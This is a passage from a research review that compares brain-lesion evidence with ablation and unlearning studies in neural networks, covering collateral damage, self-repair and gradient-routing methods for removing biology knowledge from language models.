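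Each of 278 people with aphasia after a stroke was paired with the run that had the most similar mix of responses. A response count matched if it differed from the patient's by no more than a person's score typically varies between two sessions. The closest run matched at least six of the seven counts for 97.8 per cent of patients, and all seven for 79.5 per cent.

These figures are high partly because the researchers could choose from 200,000 runs for every patient. When they used the median of each combination's 50 runs instead, 55.8 per cent of patients still had a match on at least six counts. In another check, they drew only five model results at random. At least one of these matched six counts for 35 per cent of patients on average, compared with 26 per cent when each count came from an unrelated result. So the model's errors tend to combine as patients' errors do, but the match is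 only modestly better than chance.

The exception was real words that sound like the right one, such as "buttercup" for "butterfly". These errors made up about 38 per cent of responses in patients who mainly made them, but averaged at most about 8 per cent in the model, even in the most susceptible layer. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that the model does not organise words by sound when it finds them. Four of the six patients without a good match mainly made such errors.

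The kind of damage also affected the results, as it did in the small semantic networks. In an earlier comparison with 81 patients, noise matched all seven counts for 36.5 per cent of the patients, while two ways of silencing units did so for 26.5 and 6.7 per cent.

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, tried to link errors from the same model to places in the brain. They first used patients' data to build a statistical model that predicts the site of brain damage from a person's errors. They then gave it the damaged language model's errors and compared the predicted site with scans of the five patients who had made the most similar errors. The predicted site matched the scans better than chance in 67 per cent of picture-naming conditions and 68 per cent of sentence-completion conditions. But the language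 model supplied only the list of errors, and all the information about the brain came from patients. Any list that resembled real patients' errors would probably produce similar matches, so the result is weak evidence that a layer corresponds to a brain area.

### Targeted and random damage

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares targeted lesions with random damage of the same size for two kinds of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with broken grammar, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

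The researchers trained copies of OLMoE and a comparable dense model, OLMo, on transcripts from each group of patients. They ranked experts, or groups of units in OLMo, by how much their weights contributed to this training, then damaged up to 2 per cent of them, starting with the highest-ranked. They tested the models on a text-only version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test scored from 0 to 100. The undamaged models scored 93.97 to 94.82, just above the 93.8 cutoff for normal.

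Targeted damage lowered the scores more than random damage of the same size. This suggests that the chosen parts matter more than most for language, but not that they have a special role in one kind of aphasia. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions led to similarly low scores. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion did more harm, but a single overall score cannot show whether the two lesions harmed different abilities. Sample answers suggest that they did. When asked how it was, OLMoE still gave a full sentence after random damage but only "Yes" after the Broca lesion, although one exchange is weak evidence.

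Tests of a particular ability are more informative. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), the researchers disabled 5,228 units linked to grammatical categories such as noun and verb, about 1.1 per cent of the total. This changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word in 41.2 per cent of cases, compared with 3.6 per cent when they disabled the same number of randomly chosen units in each layer.

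The difference between targeted and random damage is not always so large. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, replacing the activity of the 1 per cent of units most closely linked to a grammatical rule with its average lowered accuracy by 7.88 per cent. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82 per cent, so about three quarters of the drop may not depend on which units were chosen.

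### Specific symptoms or general breakdown?

If a lesion has caused something like Broca's aphasia, the symptoms should also appear when the model answers other questions. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a test with eleven models, which told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich. The researchers disabled attention heads until a classifier, trained largely on patients' transcripts, labelled the answer as the targeted kind of aphasia. They then restored every head that wasn't needed for this label. The classifier had a separate label for machine nonsense, such as stray brackets, to avoid mistaking it for aphasia.

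The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. But when the models with Broca or Wernicke lesions answered other prompts, only 1 of 184 answers showed the targeted kind of aphasia. The lesions did cause general damage. The lesioned models typically got 4 of 15 short questions on comprehension and repetition right, down from 8.5 before the lesions. On questions about world facts and history, the probability they assigned to the correct answer typically fell by more than half, although the researchers had targeted only language.

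For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke lesions typically shared 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion, and the total overlap was three times what chance would produce. Restoring a single head usually removed the aphasia label, but 80 per cent of the resulting answers were nonsense rather than normal speech. The paper's results on new prompts fit a general breakdown, with one answer that happens to resemble a patient's, better than they fit its description of these groups of heads as circuits for distinct language functions.

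Changing an undamaged model's activity produced more consistent symptoms than disabling heads. The researchers recorded a model's average activity as it read patients' transcripts, subtracted its average activity for healthy people's transcripts, and added the difference to the activity of an undamaged model as it wrote. On new prompts, at least one of two human experts recognised Broca-like speech in 44 of 76 answers from models pushed towards Broca's aphasia, and in 13 of 77 from models pushed towards Wernicke's aphasia. The models therefore contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of speech, even though disabling heads did not isolate it.

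Wang, Sun and colleagues found considerable overlap among experts too, although experts might be easier to separate than heads. When they damaged each of OLMoE's 1,024 experts in turn, the model's grammar score fell for 1,020 of them, and its score on judging whether sentences have similar meanings fell for 551. Most of the effects were tiny. Four experts were among the 15 most important for both abilities, and the researchers left these out when they damaged larger groups.

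Destroying the 10 per cent of experts most important for meaning reduced the correlation with human judgements from 0.57 to 0.11. Destroying the 10 per cent most important for grammar reduced accuracy from 75 to 57 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But each lesion was scored only on the ability it targeted, so the results do not establish a double dissociation.

Individual languages may be easier to remove selectively. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that ablating a shared core of about 1 per cent of the parameters disrupted models in every language. Ablating parameters important for one language caused more selective losses and left the models working overall. These losses were still only partly selective, so even these parameters did not serve one language exclusively.

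### Faces, words and animals in image networks

Some of the clearest selective losses come from networks that recognise pictures. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) used a network that had learned to tell individual pictures apart without category labels. They found units that responded most strongly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, and silenced one group at a time. They then tested the network on 1,000 categories and counted an answer as correct if the right category was among its five best guesses.

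Silencing the face units lowered accuracy by 53 percentage points on the ten categories it affected most, while silencing the scene units barely changed accuracy on those categories. Across all 1,000 categories, the accuracy losses from different lesions were nearly unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. Silencing random groups of units of the same size caused no comparable differences between categories. Training can therefore produce groups of units that affect different categories when silenced, even if nobody designs them to.

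The losses cut across ordinary categories, though. Without the face units, the network did worst on several breeds of dog and on objects often pictured with people, such as seat belts and cradles. It had trouble with animals and clothing without the body units, and with insects, padlocks and wallets without the word units. The more strongly a category had activated a group of units, the more the network's performance on that category tended to fall when those units were damaged.

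By analogy, J.B.R. might have lost musical instruments along with animals because recognizing them depends on shared information, rather than because they belong to a shared category. These results support that idea only for visual recognition, since the network had no information about what the things in its categories are used for or where animals live.

A unit's strong response to one kind of picture does not prove that the unit is necessary for the network's performance. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues, 2020) found that removing a highly selective unit slightly improved performance, while removing unselective units made it worse. Networks with both kinds did better still, so the selective units had some use. Kanda and colleagues measured the effect on the task as a whole, whereas Prince and colleagues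 removed large groups of units and examined the effect on each category.

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, built a model that processes pictures, sound and text together. They placed every unit on a flat sheet and trained neighbouring units to respond alike, as they do in the brain. When they suppressed the most face-selective 10% of units in the vision part, the model could hardly identify faces but largely kept its ability to recognise bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing units selective for those other categories left face identification almost intact.

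AlKhamissi and colleagues also found a cluster that responded to animals, including snakes, birds and primates. Ablating it would be a natural way to look for a counterpart to E.W.'s loss, but their main ablation results concern faces, bodies, scenes and objects. A literature search found no study that ablates parts of a modern image or language model and then compares living with nonliving things. Prince and colleagues' 1,000 categories include many animals and artefacts, so they would allow a first comparison for recognition. A closer parallel with the patients would also require factual questions, asked in both words and pictures.

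### When other parts make up for the damage

Ablation can also make a part look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes experiments in which ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate without further training. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a common technique that randomly disables units during training and might have explained the compensation.

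*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the same effect for single attention heads. A head's direct effect is the amount it adds to the score of the correct next word, leaving aside its influence on later parts. Compensation is the difference between two changes:

compensation = change in the word's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 2 points to the score. If ablating it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up the other 1.5. Someone who looked only at the final score would credit the head with a quarter of its direct contribution. The researchers found this compensation, though imperfect, for many heads in the later layers of several models.

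Damage may be even harder to detect in larger networks. Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms of aphasia when they ablated single layers of a model with 7 billion parameters, but symptoms appeared when they damaged several layers at once. The remaining layers may have compensated for the loss of one, or the single layers may have contributed little to these tasks.

To test recovery after retraining, Wang, Sun and colleagues left the damaged experts in OLMoE unchanged and trained the rest of the model on everyday conversations. Accuracy on grammar rose from 57 to 65 per cent, compared with 75 per cent before the damage. Training on grammar items like those in the test raised it to 99 per cent. Because this exceeds the original level, much of the gain must have been new learning.

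Compensation makes it harder to find the parts of a language model that hold its knowledge of biology. If a researcher ablates one part and the model still answers biology questions, that part may normally contribute a great deal, with other parts taking over when it is removed. Ablating the likely substitutes at the same time would help test this.

Uneven compensation could also create a false dissociation. Suppose a model relies on one attention head equally for biology and chemistry, but other heads can replace it only for chemistry. Ablating that head would harm only biology, so the head would look dedicated to biology even though the model normally uses it for both subjects.

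## What else does a model lose when it is made to unlearn a subject?

A developer who makes a model unlearn a subject does not choose which weights change, so what else the model loses depends partly on how the training procedure works.

### Three ways to unlearn a subject

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, whereas gradient ascent raises it. Gradient ascent on biology texts alone often harms other knowledge too, partly because −log *p* has no upper limit, so the procedure can go on making the model worse. Weighted Gradient Ascent, which Wybitul and colleagues use, limits this harm by also training on the retain set. Its full formula shows how it weights the biology words:

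total = ℓ(retain) − λ × average of [*p*^α × (−log *p*)] over the biology words

With α = 1, a word that the model predicts with probability 0.9 gets 90 times the weight of one it predicts with probability 0.01, so the procedure concentrates on the words the model still predicts well.

In Weight Divergence Regularization, the distance from the original weights is a root-mean-square difference:

total = ℓ(retain) − λ × √(average of (*w* − *w*₀)²)

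Here *w* is a weight's current value and *w*₀ its value before unlearning. Weights that the retain set depends on can't change much without raising ℓ(retain), so the others tend to change most. The model gets worse at biology because the retain set has no biology text to limit changes to the weights that biology depends on.

RMU, which acts on the model's internal activity, usually minimises

total = ‖*h*(biology) − *c* × *u*‖² + β × ‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖²

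where *h* is the activity at one chosen layer, *h*₀ is the activity of the original model at the same layer, *u* is a random direction, *c* sets how far to push and β sets how strongly to protect activity on retain texts. When the model reads about biology, later layers receive activity that says little about the text. In Wybitul and colleagues' version, RMU changes only feed-forward weights, in the chosen layer and the two before it.

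### Plotting forgetting against retained performance

All three methods have a setting, such as λ, that controls the balance between forgetting and damage. Researchers run a method at several settings and plot each resulting model as a point, with the rise in forget-set loss on one axis and the rise in retain-set loss on the other. They drop any model if another does at least as well on both measures and better on one, and the remaining points form a curve. For example, suppose two settings both raise the loss on a biology forget set by 0.4, but one raises the retain-set loss by 0.03 and the other by 0.05. Only the model with the 0.03 rise stays on the curve.

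Wybitul and colleagues drew such curves from four to six settings per method, each repeated with five random seeds. Retain loss rose about a hundred times less with RMU than with Weight Divergence Regularization. The damage was greater in adjacent subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, than on the retain set.

A curve is only as good as its measure of forgetting, because a method that removes little will also harm little. Peleg and colleagues used RMU to make a small language model forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster. When they asked about 25 facts directly, the model still knew 4 per cent of them, down from 92. When they added indirect questions, such as one about "the disaster of January 1986", it revealed 80 per cent. When they stated a fact and asked which event it belonged to, it was right every time. RMU's mild side effects in this experiment are therefore no evidence of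 clean removal. (Whether such knowledge remains stored in a model is a separate question.)

### How an average can hide a narrow loss

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the retain set into examples closely related to the forget set and the rest. In one experiment, an image network sorted pictures into broad classes such as "fish". The forget set was aquarium fish, and the related examples were the other four kinds of fish. The table gives accuracy on new pictures for gradient ascent, two other published methods and the paper's own method.

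| | Aquarium fish (to forget) | Four other kinds of fish | 95 other kinds of thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Gradient ascent | 56% | 59% | 81% |
| SalUn | 3% | 35% | 72% |
| DELETE | 1% | 3% | 82% |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 2% | 78% | 81% |

After DELETE, the network could hardly recognise any fish, and its accuracy on them had fallen by 77 percentage points. A developer who saw only the average accuracy on the retain set would miss this loss. Fish make up only 4 of the 99 retained kinds, so the average fell by just 6 points, from 85 to 79 per cent.

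The result was similar when the forget set was dogs and the related examples were other mammals. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the other mammals from 95 to 17 per cent, and on everything else from 93 to 76.

These tests make the problem unusually hard because the right answer for both an aquarium fish and a trout was "fish". A network could meet the goal simply by never giving that answer, but it would then get trout wrong too. This network had only the broad class to lose, so it could not keep that class and lose the finer knowledge, as J.B.R. usually did.

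Cheng and colleagues' method works in two stages. It raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on unrelated pictures at its original level. It then retrains the network on the related pictures, leaving out of each step whatever would change the average loss on the other two sets. When the researchers first tried this, the average loss on the forget set stayed level, but the network began to recognise aquarium fish again. It had become right about some of the pictures and even more wrong about others, so an average had hidden a change here too. They solved the problem by also preserving the spread of the losses. To do this, they sorted the losses from before and after the step and penalised the distance

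*W*₂ = √(average of (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)²)

where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the *i*-th smallest losses in the two lists. The method protects close relatives well, but the developer has to identify them beforehand.

Unlearning can cause narrow losses that standard tests miss. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, tested a model from which RMU had removed hazardous biology. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, its accuracy fell only from 58.5 to 57.4 per cent. The researchers then wrote 105 harmless open questions around keywords from the forget set, and another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average grade fell from 7.8 to 4.5, and 46 per cent of the answers received the lowest grade. The model could not answer coherently when asked how virology relates to medicine and other sciences.

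Part of this contrast may come from the format, since a multiple-choice exam only requires choosing among given answers. J.B.R. also did far better when choosing among five pictures than when defining a word.

Ko and colleagues also trained a separate model to search for questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. It found 75 for the RMU model, and 98.7 per cent of the answers received the lowest grade. The researchers kept only questions that had already produced very bad answers, so this figure is not a general failure rate. The search does show that the RMU model failed on some questions that the original model could answer.

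Repairing the losses was difficult. Ko and colleagues tried with a model that had unlearned harmful answers by another method. They added the questions it had failed to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, but in each round they searched again and found new failures. The share of lowest grades on the keyword questions went from 38.5 per cent to 8.1 after one round, 65.2 after two and 27.6 after three.

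### How damage falls with distance

*PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) reports measurements of how far damage spreads from the forget set. The researchers used a small language model to turn each of a collection of Wikipedia passages into a list of 384 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar lists. They then used a clustering procedure to find ten groups, which they treated as domains, and discarded passages that fitted none. From each domain they drew ten forget sets of 50 passages, making 100 sets in all.

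They measured damage on the forget set, on other passages from the same domain, and on passages from the nine other domains. Damage here is the ratio of the model's perplexity after unlearning to its perplexity before, so a ratio of 1 means no change. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so for a single passage the ratio is *e*^Δℓ.

The experiment tested three unlearning methods on two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The methods were plain gradient ascent, with no retain set to limit the damage; NPO, which treats the forget texts as answers to avoid; and UNDIAL, which trains the model on its own predictions after making the unwanted words less likely. In all six combinations of model and method, average damage was greatest on the forget set, smaller on other text in the same domain and smallest outside that domain.

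For Llama with gradient ascent, the average ratios were 5.20, 3.80 and 2.42. On a logarithmic scale, the damage to other domains was about half the damage to the forget set. The amount of damage depended heavily on the method. Gradient ascent raised Qwen's perplexity on the forget set almost thirteenfold, while NPO and UNDIAL raised forget-set perplexity by between 5 and 65 per cent in the two models.

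A model's perplexity can rise without the model losing facts, so Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages and tested Llama on them after gradient ascent.

| | Perplexity ratio | Correct before | Correct after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Same domain | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other domains | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

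The order is the same, but the same domain lost only 0.7 points more than the others. Most of the loss outside the forget set may therefore have been general damage from a harsh method. J.B.R.'s loss was far more selective. The same-domain figures may also include some direct overlap. The researchers separated passages rather than whole articles, so a forget set and its comparison set could contain passages from the same article.

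*PreUnlearn* measured closeness with a separate language model. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) instead measures the distance between retained examples and the forget set in representation space, and compares a model's answers before and after unlearning. The closer a retained example was to the forget set, the more the model's answer to it changed. To reduce these changes, the paper proposes training more often on nearby retained examples.

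### Predicting the damage beforehand

Su and colleagues next tried to predict the damage without running the unlearning. For each pair of a forget set and an evaluation set, they predicted how much of the damage would spread:

ρ = log(perplexity ratio on the evaluation set) / log(perplexity ratio on the forget set)

A value of 0 means that the model performs no worse on the evaluation set after unlearning, and 1 means that its performance drops as much there as on the forget set. The predictors used 80 features of the texts, such as length, variety of words and how similar the passages in a set are to one another.

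The most useful features for predicting damage compared the forget set with the evaluation set. The distance between the two sets' centres was by far the strongest predictor, and the model lost more on evaluation sets closer to the forget set. Forget sets made of long, similar passages also did more harm. Features of the evaluation set alone were less useful.

The researchers kept one domain out of the training. On that domain, the best of three kinds of predictor explained 87 per cent of the variation in ρ for Llama and 89 per cent for Qwen when the method was UNDIAL. The figures were 71 and 75 per cent for gradient ascent, and 58 and 69 per cent for NPO. Picking the best predictor after seeing the results makes these figures generous. For Qwen with gradient ascent, the three predictors ranged from 26 to 75 per cent.

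How well the predictors rank risks is less clear. For gradient ascent, the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.93 in one place and 0.54 for Llama in another, apparently from the same kind of test. In the comparison that gave 0.54, distance and similarity between the centres alone achieved 0.43.

These results fit part of the correlated-structure prediction, that damage should be worst near the removed subject. They don't test the more distinctive part, that the model should confuse items with close neighbours, because Su and colleagues compared sets of passages rather than individual facts. None of the features they describe records what kind of information or skill a passage requires, so the results don't test the sensory-functional prediction either.

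### Which of the targeted facts survive

Connections between facts may also affect how completely a model forgets its target. Shah, Hu and Le, in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025, revised in 2026), studied two subjects, the Harry Potter novels and United States senators from 2000 to 2010. For each subject they drew a network of people, places and other items, linking those that appeared together in the source texts. They then scored each question by the items it named:

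score = sum over the named items of (number of mentions × 0.85^*d*)

where *d* is the number of links between an item and the nearest of the subject's most prominent figures. A question that named Harry Potter once and a character two links away once would score 1 + 0.72 = 1.72.

Four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters answered 1,200 questions on each subject. Before unlearning, they did better on questions about better-connected facts, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning with WHP, which trains the model to continue the forget texts with generic alternatives, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a term that protects the retain set, they were negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, at −0.14 to −0.25, so the best-connected facts were slightly more likely to be lost.

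Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly. If so, connections that help a model recall a fact can also expose that fact to damage. In the small lesioned networks, the kind of damage could also determine which category suffered more. But the correlations are weak, since even a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation.

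The researchers tested for a causal effect by rewording questions to name more or fewer connected items while keeping the underlying question the same. The table shows the share answered correctly.

| | After WHP | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring questions, before and after raising the score | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
| High-scoring questions, before and after lowering the score | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

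The changes go in the predicted directions, but the experiment altered the questions, not the connections between facts in the model. The extra names may simply have been useful clues after WHP. That can't explain why the names made answers worse after gradient ascent, though they might have triggered the suppression themselves. The study concerns facts the models were supposed to forget, so it provides little evidence about damage to retained subjects.

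### Damage that follows words and forms of question

J.B.R. lost knowledge of musical instruments as well as animals, although the two are different subjects. By analogy, unlearning might harm a model's answers to questions on an unrelated subject because those questions share something else with the forget set. The closest evidence concerns the form of a question.

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, made a language model forget facts about ten famous people. They tested it on people in the same professions, on people closely linked to the ten, and on unrelated questions with the same form. If the forget set asked when J. K. Rowling was born, for example, a question of the same form asked when Nelson Mandela was born. To measure similarity of form, they masked the names and counted the single-character edits needed to turn one question into the other:

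similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer question)

They then calculated the percentage change in the model's average score on each set. With all four unlearning methods, the score fell most on questions of the same form, and fell less, by similar amounts, on the other two sets. It fell even further on questions that shared both form and profession, or form and a close link. The result for form held in a second experiment with fictional authors.

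The larger loss may come from the kind of information the questions ask for rather than their form, because every question of the form "When was X born?" asks for a date of birth. The larger loss remained when Chang and Lee reworded the questions, which suggests that more than the exact wording matters. But the experiment can't separate the effect of form from that of the information requested. If unlearning had weakened the model's recall of birth dates in general, this would resemble the sensory-functional prediction, in which damage affects one kind of information across subjects.

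Another finding suggests that sentence structure itself plays a role. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that an unlearned model's internal representations of forgotten sentences are much closer to those of sentences with the same structure than to those of sentences about the same person.

In their Challenger experiment, Peleg and colleagues tested the effects of question form and shared words separately. One set of questions had the same form as the forget set but a different subject, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Another used a word from the forget set in an unrelated sense, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. GradDiff combines unweighted gradient ascent with training on the retain set. JensUn++, the researchers' own method, trains the model to decline to answer.

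| | General knowledge | Same form | Shared word | Other facts about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 86 | 36 | 70 | 44 |
| GradDiff | 64 | 6 | 42 | 0 |
| NPO | 85 | 26 | 58 | 16 |
| RMU | 84 | 34 | 56 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 87 | 36 | 70 | 0 |

After NPO, general knowledge was almost intact, but the model did worse on questions that shared only a form or a word with the forget set. RMU mainly affected the questions that shared a word. The effect appeared with every capitalized "Challenger" but not with lowercase "challenger", which looks more like a response to a word than a loss of knowledge. The scores in the two middle columns are all even numbers, so each set probably had only about 50 questions, and a 10-point fall would be about five answers.

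JensUn++ harmed neither set, so this damage is avoidable. The damage also depended heavily on the retain set, which in this experiment contained no questions that shared only a form or a word with the forget set, and no other facts about the shuttle. When Peleg and colleagues added such questions, GradDiff's average score on the retained material rose from 24 to 45 per cent. It had been 51 per cent before unlearning.

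There is little evidence that unlearning one subject damages others that rely on the same skill. None of these experiments removed a subject and then tested a skill it shares with a distant subject, such as reasoning about molecular structure, using equally difficult questions that don't need the skill as a comparison. A shared form or word is a much shallower link than whatever connected violins and parrots in J.B.R.'s brain.

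## Does separating kinds of knowledge inside a network reduce the damage?

Unlearning starts from a trained model, in which biology and chemistry may already share many weights. A developer who expects to remove biology later could instead train the model so that the two subjects share fewer weights. Whether this reduces the damage depends on two properties that are easy to confuse: localisation (where the network stores its biology) and entanglement (how much other subjects use the same weights).

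Suppose a model's knowledge of biology and its knowledge of chemistry depend on the same 100 units in a single layer. The developer knows where those units are but can't ablate them to remove the biology without losing the chemistry too. Suppose instead that the biology depends on 100 units scattered over every layer, and no other subject uses them. Those units would be much harder to find, but ablating them would do no other harm.

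### Choosing where a network learns a subject

Training handles each example in two passes. In the forward pass, the network makes a prediction. The backward pass then computes each weight's gradient, which is how much a small change in that weight would change the loss. Training uses these gradients to adjust the weights, so every example can change every weight.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply the gradients in the backward pass by numbers that depend on the example, usually 1 to keep a gradient and 0 to block it. If they block the gradients from biology texts everywhere except in one group of units, the network can learn from those texts only in that group.

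To remove a subject this way, the researchers add extra units to some layers, train the network from scratch while directing the unwanted material into those units, and then delete the units. A little further training on other text repairs some of the damage. They tested the method on a small model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove what it learned from stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland. When some of these stories had no label, the method removed more of the subject than filtering out the labelled ones did. However, the model also became worse at the other stories, especially when the researchers had directed more text into the extra units.

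The method still works when some labels are missing because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the network's running total. After training, the words most closely tied to that number also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. They propose that the routed examples create units that also help predict related text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

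In their largest model, which had 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology to chosen units. Ablating those units initially caused general damage, raising the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The damage was greater on virology texts only after they briefly retrained the model on ordinary text and two virology examples. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level for virology and 0.03 above it for ordinary text.

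### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* introduces Selective Gradient Masking, a variant that also prepares the network for the later ablation. The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. Wikipedia's topic classifier labeled the articles, and the training procedure varied with the label.

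| Article | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Whole network active | Gradients set to zero outside the biology part | Only the biology part |
| A random tenth of all other articles | Biology part switched off | Normal | Everything except the biology part |
| The remaining nine tenths | Whole network active | Normal | All |

When the model trains on a biology article, the biology part can use what the rest of the network has learned about English, but the article changes only the biology part. The articles in the second row train the network to work without the biology part, so that ablation doesn't give later layers a kind of input they weren't trained on. The third row allows absorption. If an article on medicine mentions a virus, the biology part may already be good at predicting the next word, and most of the learning then happens there.

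The earlier version of gradient routing blocked gradients as they passed back through the network. This also disturbed what other weights learned, and some shared weights could still learn from the forget set. Selective Gradient Masking computes every gradient normally and discards only the unwanted updates.

After training, the researchers set the biology part of the network to zero and compared the result with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. Equal differences in loss can represent very different amounts of learning, so the researchers calculated how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach each loss. A penalty of 38 per cent means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 62 per cent of its full training computation.

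| Penalty | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models improved on general knowledge because they used the same computation on fewer subjects. Selective Gradient Masking removed the most biology. It left the model with about as much as an ordinary model would learn using 1 per cent of the computation, compared with 4 or 5 per cent for the filters. It also had the highest biology loss at any given loss on the other subjects throughout training, which is why the researchers prefer it.

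The final scores are less favourable, because weak filtering removed nearly as much biology and did much less harm to neighbouring subjects. The researchers concede that filtering might be practical in this setting. Their main objection is that the passages a filter misses stay in the training data, and a second experiment supports it. They trained a smaller model on stories in English and Spanish and left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million words and word fragments, unlabelled. Filtering would have left all of these in the training data. After ablation, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 of them, less than 1 per cent. The leak was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

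Whether the 38 per cent penalty counts as collateral damage depends on what a developer wants to keep. Some of it is unavoidable, since even the weak filter caused a 7 per cent penalty, presumably because a model learns some medicine from biology articles. Much of the rest may come from losing biology that the model learned from medical articles and stored in the biology part. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing one capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and claim only that routing can make the trade-off more efficient.

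The model was also poor at biology before ablation, with a penalty of 85 per cent, because only a small part of the network could learn from biology articles. It therefore differs from a patient such as J.B.R., who presumably knew a normal amount about animals before his illness. The researchers tried a looser version, with a larger biology part and some weights that all articles could change. Its penalty on biology was 30 per cent before ablation and 88 per cent afterwards. A developer who wants the model to be competent at biology before ablation has to accept a less complete removal.

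### Several removable parts in larger models

Roland and colleagues extended the approach to several subjects at once. Each layer of their model has a large core that is always active and a small module for each special subject. Virology text, for example, also activates the virology module. Training on that text always updates the module but updates the core only part of the time (half the time in their main experiment). During training on general text, a random module is sometimes active, so the core learns to work with or without one. The developer can later ablate any combination of modules.

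One such modular model was compared with five models trained on differently filtered sets of children's stories. A score of 1 means a model predicts a kind of story as well as an ordinary model does, and 0.65 means it does as well as the ordinary model did 65 per cent of the way through training. On the special topics it was meant to keep, the modular model scored 0.95, and the filtered models scored 0.96. On stories about deadlines, which it was meant to lose the ability to predict, it scored 0.61, and the filtered models scored 0.65.

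The filtered models had never seen a story from that category, so the 0.65 reflects only what they learned from other stories. However well a designer has separated a part, removing it cannot be expected to take a model below this level of ability without harming what it knows about other things.

Roland and colleagues then trained a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It matched filtering on both the subjects it kept and those it lost, and was nearly as good as an ordinary model on general text. The results stayed close to those of filtering in models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. This partly answers the worry that separation works only in very small networks, although 5 billion parameters is still small for a commercial model.

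### Changing the model and keeping the unlearning method

These experiments ablate a part of the network built to be removed, so they do not show whether separation would also help ordinary unlearning, which has no such part to switch off. To test this, Wybitul and colleagues trained six models of 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia articles. One had only ordinary training, and the other five used Selective Gradient Masking for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the training steps. The researchers left the biology part in place and ran the same three unlearning methods on every model. The methods used no information about how each model had been trained.

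This is close to the fair test of clean removal proposed earlier. Previous studies of entanglement kept one model and varied the forget set or the unlearning method, so their results could reflect those changes rather than entanglement.

The researchers first checked that masking had the intended effect. More masking moved the models' representations of biology further from the rest on all three measures of separation described earlier. The largest step came between 40 and 60 per cent masking, so the models fell into two groups of three, one more separated than the other.

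They then compared the damage when each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4. The table shows how much less the loss on other subjects rose in the most separated models than in the ordinary one.

| Unlearning method | Retained subjects | Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Gradient Ascent | About 4 times smaller | About 4 times smaller |
| Weight Divergence Regularization | About 1.3 times smaller | Smaller, but within the margin of error |
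| RMU | About 4 times smaller | No clear order |

Weighted Gradient Ascent gave the clearest result. The models split into the same two groups by amount of damage, and the ordinary model was damaged most at every level of forgetting. With Weight Divergence Regularization, the error ranges overlapped even on the retained subjects, so that result is weak evidence by itself. With RMU, the one exception was the model with 20 per cent masking, which did about as well as the most separated ones.

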